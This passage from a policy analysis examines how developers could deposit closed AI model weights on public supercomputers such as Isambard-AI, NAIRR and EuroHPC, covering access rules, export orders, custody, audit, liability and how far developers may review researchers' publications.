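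The published terms are undated, and the university can change them by posting a new version, with advance notice of important changes. No separate agreement for government users appears to be public, but one may well exist. The AI Security Institute has its own share of the machine, and the university can agree in writing to admit projects without a UKRI grant.

### The OFFICIAL ceiling

The university forbids any work on Isambard-AI above OFFICIAL, the government's lowest classification. It allows work marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a label for OFFICIAL information that needs more care, but users must apply suitable controls because the facility doesn't apply them automatically.

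Making users responsible for the confidentiality of their files makes sense on a machine that gives thousands of people the same service, since its staff can't know which files are sensitive. Users can encrypt stored files, tighten permissions and keep the project team small. But confidentiality also depends on things they can't control, such as who the administrators are, whether flaws in the operating system get fixed and which other projects share the network.

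The ceiling doesn't rule out closed weights, because a private company's files have no government classification unless the government gives them one. The ceiling could still limit the research, since officials who wanted to test a model with classified questions about weapons, for example, would have to do it elsewhere. The government reserves the next level, SECRET, for information that needs protection from determined and highly capable attackers. A developer worried about foreign intelligence services faces much the same threat.

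### Publishing results and making money

The University of Bristol passes on to users two duties from its own grant. *Schedule 1*, an excerpt from the grant terms, makes the university and its funder responsible for ensuring that users "disseminate the useful results" of their research and don't conduct it for private or commercial gain.

The duty to publish applies to results, so it wouldn't cover weights that existed before the project. A fine-tuned copy is harder to classify. Rights arising from work on the machine belong to whoever generates them unless the parties agree otherwise, so a researcher might own the changes to a model that still belongs to the developer. Someone could also argue that the altered model was a "useful result" and should be public. A deposit agreement would have to rule this out explicitly.

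The University of Bristol's *Schedule 4* includes research on reducing the risks of frontier AI, "particularly AI safety", among the work the grant supports, so the grant's purpose is no obstacle. The grant runs until December 2029, with a possible extra year, and any deposit of weights would need to end within that term.

The programme's funders have been more flexible about commercial use than the access terms, which appear to ban it outright. UKRI's Rapid Access route gives small and medium-sized businesses 20,000 GPU hours to develop AI products before they go on sale. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can get up to 1 million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. UKRI may regard product development as research until the product is on the market, or it may relax the ban in its offer letters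 to successful applicants.

Some closed weights are therefore probably on Isambard-AI already. A start-up that trains its own model there has to keep the weights on the machine, at least during training. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported in June that more than 200 applicants had sought computing time, including founders building "frontier AI models". Few spies would want a start-up's model as much as one from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the start-ups show that a business can bring a secret model to the machine.

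Free computing for a company also counts as a subsidy. Under the government's *AI open access call* (2026), computing time can cover at most 35% of a medium-sized company's project costs if the work is experimental development, and the company must pay the rest itself. A large developer could largely avoid this limit by lending its model to academics who apply for the time themselves.

### NAIRR's registers and open results

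The NAIRR Task Force wanted the American programme to be open about its projects as well as their results. In its 2023 plan, the Task Force called for public registers listing each project's team, data, research questions, methods and expected delivery dates. It also expected data, code and publications from federally funded research to be public "to the extent possible".

That qualification leaves room for closed weights, since they can't be published and stay secret. The researchers' code is a harder case, because a program written to inspect a particular model may reveal how many layers it has and how they connect. Someone would have to check the code before release.

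A register entry naming the researchers on a closed-weights project would also give spies a list of people to bribe or hack. The programme could publish the research questions and delivery dates at the start and add the names once the researchers no longer had access. The dates would let the public see when promised findings had failed to appear.

The Task Force's recommendations are not binding, and it isn't clear how many of them NAIRR has made conditions for its users. NAIRR's machines have many owners, so the terms that matter most to a developer are probably those of the organisation that would hold the weights.

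The Task Force would have allowed large companies only limited use of NAIRR, for research in the public interest. A developer would fit more naturally as a contributor, as OpenAI was when it offered credits. It would provide a model for others to study, so it wouldn't need computing time of its own.

### Science and industry routes in EuroHPC

According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, the European supercomputers are open to any European organisation, including companies, for "Open Science research", which means the results must be available for open access. Users also agree to acknowledge the machine in their publications, contribute to events that share the results, and submit a report when their access ends.

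The AI factories have separate calls for industrial innovation, open only to companies, and for science, open to universities, research institutes, public authorities and companies. EuroHPC JU's general conditions for AI factory users include the same requirements on acknowledgement, events and a report, but nothing on open access, confidentiality or ownership of results. Individual calls may add rules on all three.

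Independent research on a closed model doesn't fit either the industrial call or the science call well. A company could probably use the industrial call to run its own model without publishing much, but academics can't apply to it. They can apply to the science call, but the developer would have no assurance that the model would stay secret. The simplest solution is for academics to apply for the computing time and for the developer to sign a confidentiality agreement with the host. That agreement would also have to limit what the researchers' final report could reveal about the model.

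A host may have more freedom with its own share of the computing time. EuroHPC JU allocates between 35% and 50% of the time on the supercomputers covered by its access page. The rest presumably goes to the host and the countries that helped pay for the machine, and they could set their own rules for a closed-weights project.

### Who could agree to an exception

Nobody in any of the three programmes seems able to approve a deposit alone. The table shows who would probably have to agree to each part of it, judging by who pays for the machines, who allocates time on them and who runs them.

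| What needs approval | Isambard-AI | NAIRR | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | UKRI and its government department; the university for its own small share | The body that allocates the time, together with the machine's owner | EuroHPC JU for its share; the host and its national funders for the rest |
| Changes to rules on publication or commercial use | UKRI | The agency that funds the research or the machine | EuroHPC JU for its own calls |
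| Secrecy, administrators, audits and liability | University of Bristol | The machine's owner | The hosting entity |

The Bristol centre (BriCS) has the least say over computing time. Its *Applying for Access* states that the centre is "not permitted to grant or extend" allocations. Williams and Alam noted in 2024 that UKRI manages access and has discretion over how people use Isambard-AI. UKRI now makes the final decisions on the open access call with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which appears to have taken over DSIT's role.

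The university could offer a developer a higher liability limit or stricter rules for administrators. The university alone couldn't waive the duty to publish, because that duty is a condition of its grant. UKRI might also have to consult the government before a major change, since the Treasury provided the money.

In the United States, the Task Force wanted NAIRR researchers to go through the existing approval process for any government-owned machine. If NAIRR still follows that principle, its operations centre couldn't require Oak Ridge to accept a model.

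A developer would also have to consider confidentiality before the project started, because in the latest British open access call each applicant reviewed up to five of the others' proposals. Reviewers could have included people working for a rival, so a proposal for a closed model should put its technical details in a confidential annex. UKRI and the department can also pause a project for urgent national work, and the developer would need to know what would happen to its weights during the pause.

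### American export orders

Most of the leading developers are American, so sending their weights to Bristol or a EuroHPC site would be an export. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a US rule effective from 19 November 2026 removes one obstacle, an export control on advanced model weights that the government had already said it wouldn't enforce.

The US government can still restrict a particular model at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly block foreigners alone, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted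 the controls within weeks, after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

If Bristol had held the weights of either model that June, its British researchers would probably have had to stop work the same day. A NAIRR site would have had to exclude any foreign doctoral student on the project. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the American export control agency told Congress the order hadn't needed review by other departments. Another order could therefore arrive just as suddenly. A public programme should be prepared for a deposited model to become unavailable at any time, and avoid making a long study depend on it.

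### Terms for a deposit agreement

A deposit agreement would have to override the standard terms wherever the two conflicted. The developer and the host would sign it, and so would the funder if the agreement affected publication. Isambard-AI is a useful starting point because the University of Bristol's *Data Processing Terms* already include several of the promises a developer would want. Those terms apply only to personal data, so all of the promises would need to be rewritten to cover weights.

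Custody terms would require the host to keep the weights only on named equipment, make no other copies, and accept responsibility for keeping them secret. The developer would hold the encryption key or choose who holds it. Bristol's standard terms contain no such promise. The FRIDGE project's written division of duties between host and operator could serve as a template.

**Permitted research.** Bristol already limits users to the project they described in their application. The agreement would add a list of allowed experiments, such as reading activations or removing safety training, and forbid anyone to take away an altered copy of the model or train an imitation model on its outputs. The developer would approve these types of experiment once, at the start, because approving every research question separately could let it steer researchers away from its weak points.

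**Administrator access.** For personal data, Bristol binds its staff to confidentiality and asks the user before bringing in another company to process the data. The developer would also need new terms requiring a list of every administrator who could access the weights, a record of each access, and a second person's approval.

**Audit.** Bristol lets users inspect how it handles personal data, with reasonable notice, during working hours and usually at their own expense. It can withhold information that is confidential to its suppliers or other users. For model weights, an independent assessor should be able to inspect without notice and see the confidential information, under a duty not to disclose it. The host would probably agree to this only if the developer or the funder paid.

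Bristol promises to report a breach of personal data "without undue delay". A developer would want a call within an hour of a suspected theft of its weights. The host should also report incidents that could lead to a theft, such as a stolen administrator's password. The host would need someone on duty at night who knew whom to call.

**Liability.** The £1,000 limit applies to personal data too, so the parties would have to negotiate this term from scratch. A leading model may be worth more than the £225 million that Isambard-AI cost, so no university could sensibly promise full compensation. The host could accept liability for negligence up to the limit of its insurance, and the government could cover more if it wanted the research badly enough. The developer would still bear most of the loss, and the right to inspect the host and cut off the key would be worth more to it than a larger claim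 for damages.

The host would tell the developer about any official demand for the weights before complying, unless the law forbade it, and would refuse requests that weren't legally binding. It would also have to plan for freedom of information requests, because UKRI may have to release information about grants. The law has exemptions for trade secrets, but a journalist might still learn that a deposit existed. If a foreign government issued an export order, the developer should be able to suspend access at once, but it should have to show the funder the order so that it couldn't invent one to stop an awkward study.

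**Return or deletion.** Users instruct Bristol to delete personal data within 60 days of a project's end, unless they ask for it back. For weights, the host should destroy its copy of the key on the last day, then wipe the storage and memory and give the developer a signed record of these steps. The agreement would have to cover altered copies and saved activations as well as the original files.

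A developer that rents computers from a commercial cloud company presumably negotiates many of the same terms. The main difference in a public programme is that outsiders would study the model and expect to publish their findings.

### Who decides what researchers can publish

Developers have good reasons to see a paper before publication. It might reveal part of the model's design, explain how to bypass safeguards still in use, or include working attack code. Some of these details would also endanger the public, so a programme should be willing to withhold them from publication.

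But the public pays for the machine, and the research may be meant to check the developer's claims about its own product. Suppose ten teams study a model and three find serious faults. If the developer can block those three papers, the public sees only the seven studies that found no serious faults, and will get the wrong idea even if all seven are honest.

Access that depends entirely on goodwill can also end without warning. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. According to Kelly, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic has kept at least one recent model from AISI. A signed, fixed-term deposit agreement would give researchers more certainty, at least about the model they were studying.

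Smart Thinking's summary of a paper, apparently by RUSI, on outside testing includes a recommendation that security concerns shouldn't get in the way of "safety-critical evaluation". This is hard to apply because a developer can describe almost any embarrassing finding as a security concern.

The agreement should therefore limit the grounds for objecting and set a deadline. The developer might have 30 days to ask for the removal of details that would help someone steal or misuse the model. If it didn't reply in time, the researchers could publish. If the researchers disagreed with a request, an independent reviewer who had seen the full paper would decide. The developer could also ask for a delay of up to 90 days to fix a flaw, a common period in software security. If the researchers removed anything, they would say so in the paper, even if they couldn't explain what it was.

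Isambard-AI's published terms require researchers to publish useful results but don't mention review by a company. Letting a developer briefly delay a paper or delete a few details would probably be compatible with that duty, but letting it veto publication wouldn't be, and UKRI should refuse to grant a veto. Some developers might then decline to provide their weights. That would be a real loss, but a programme that accepted a veto would take on the risk of the weights being stolen without getting independent research in return.
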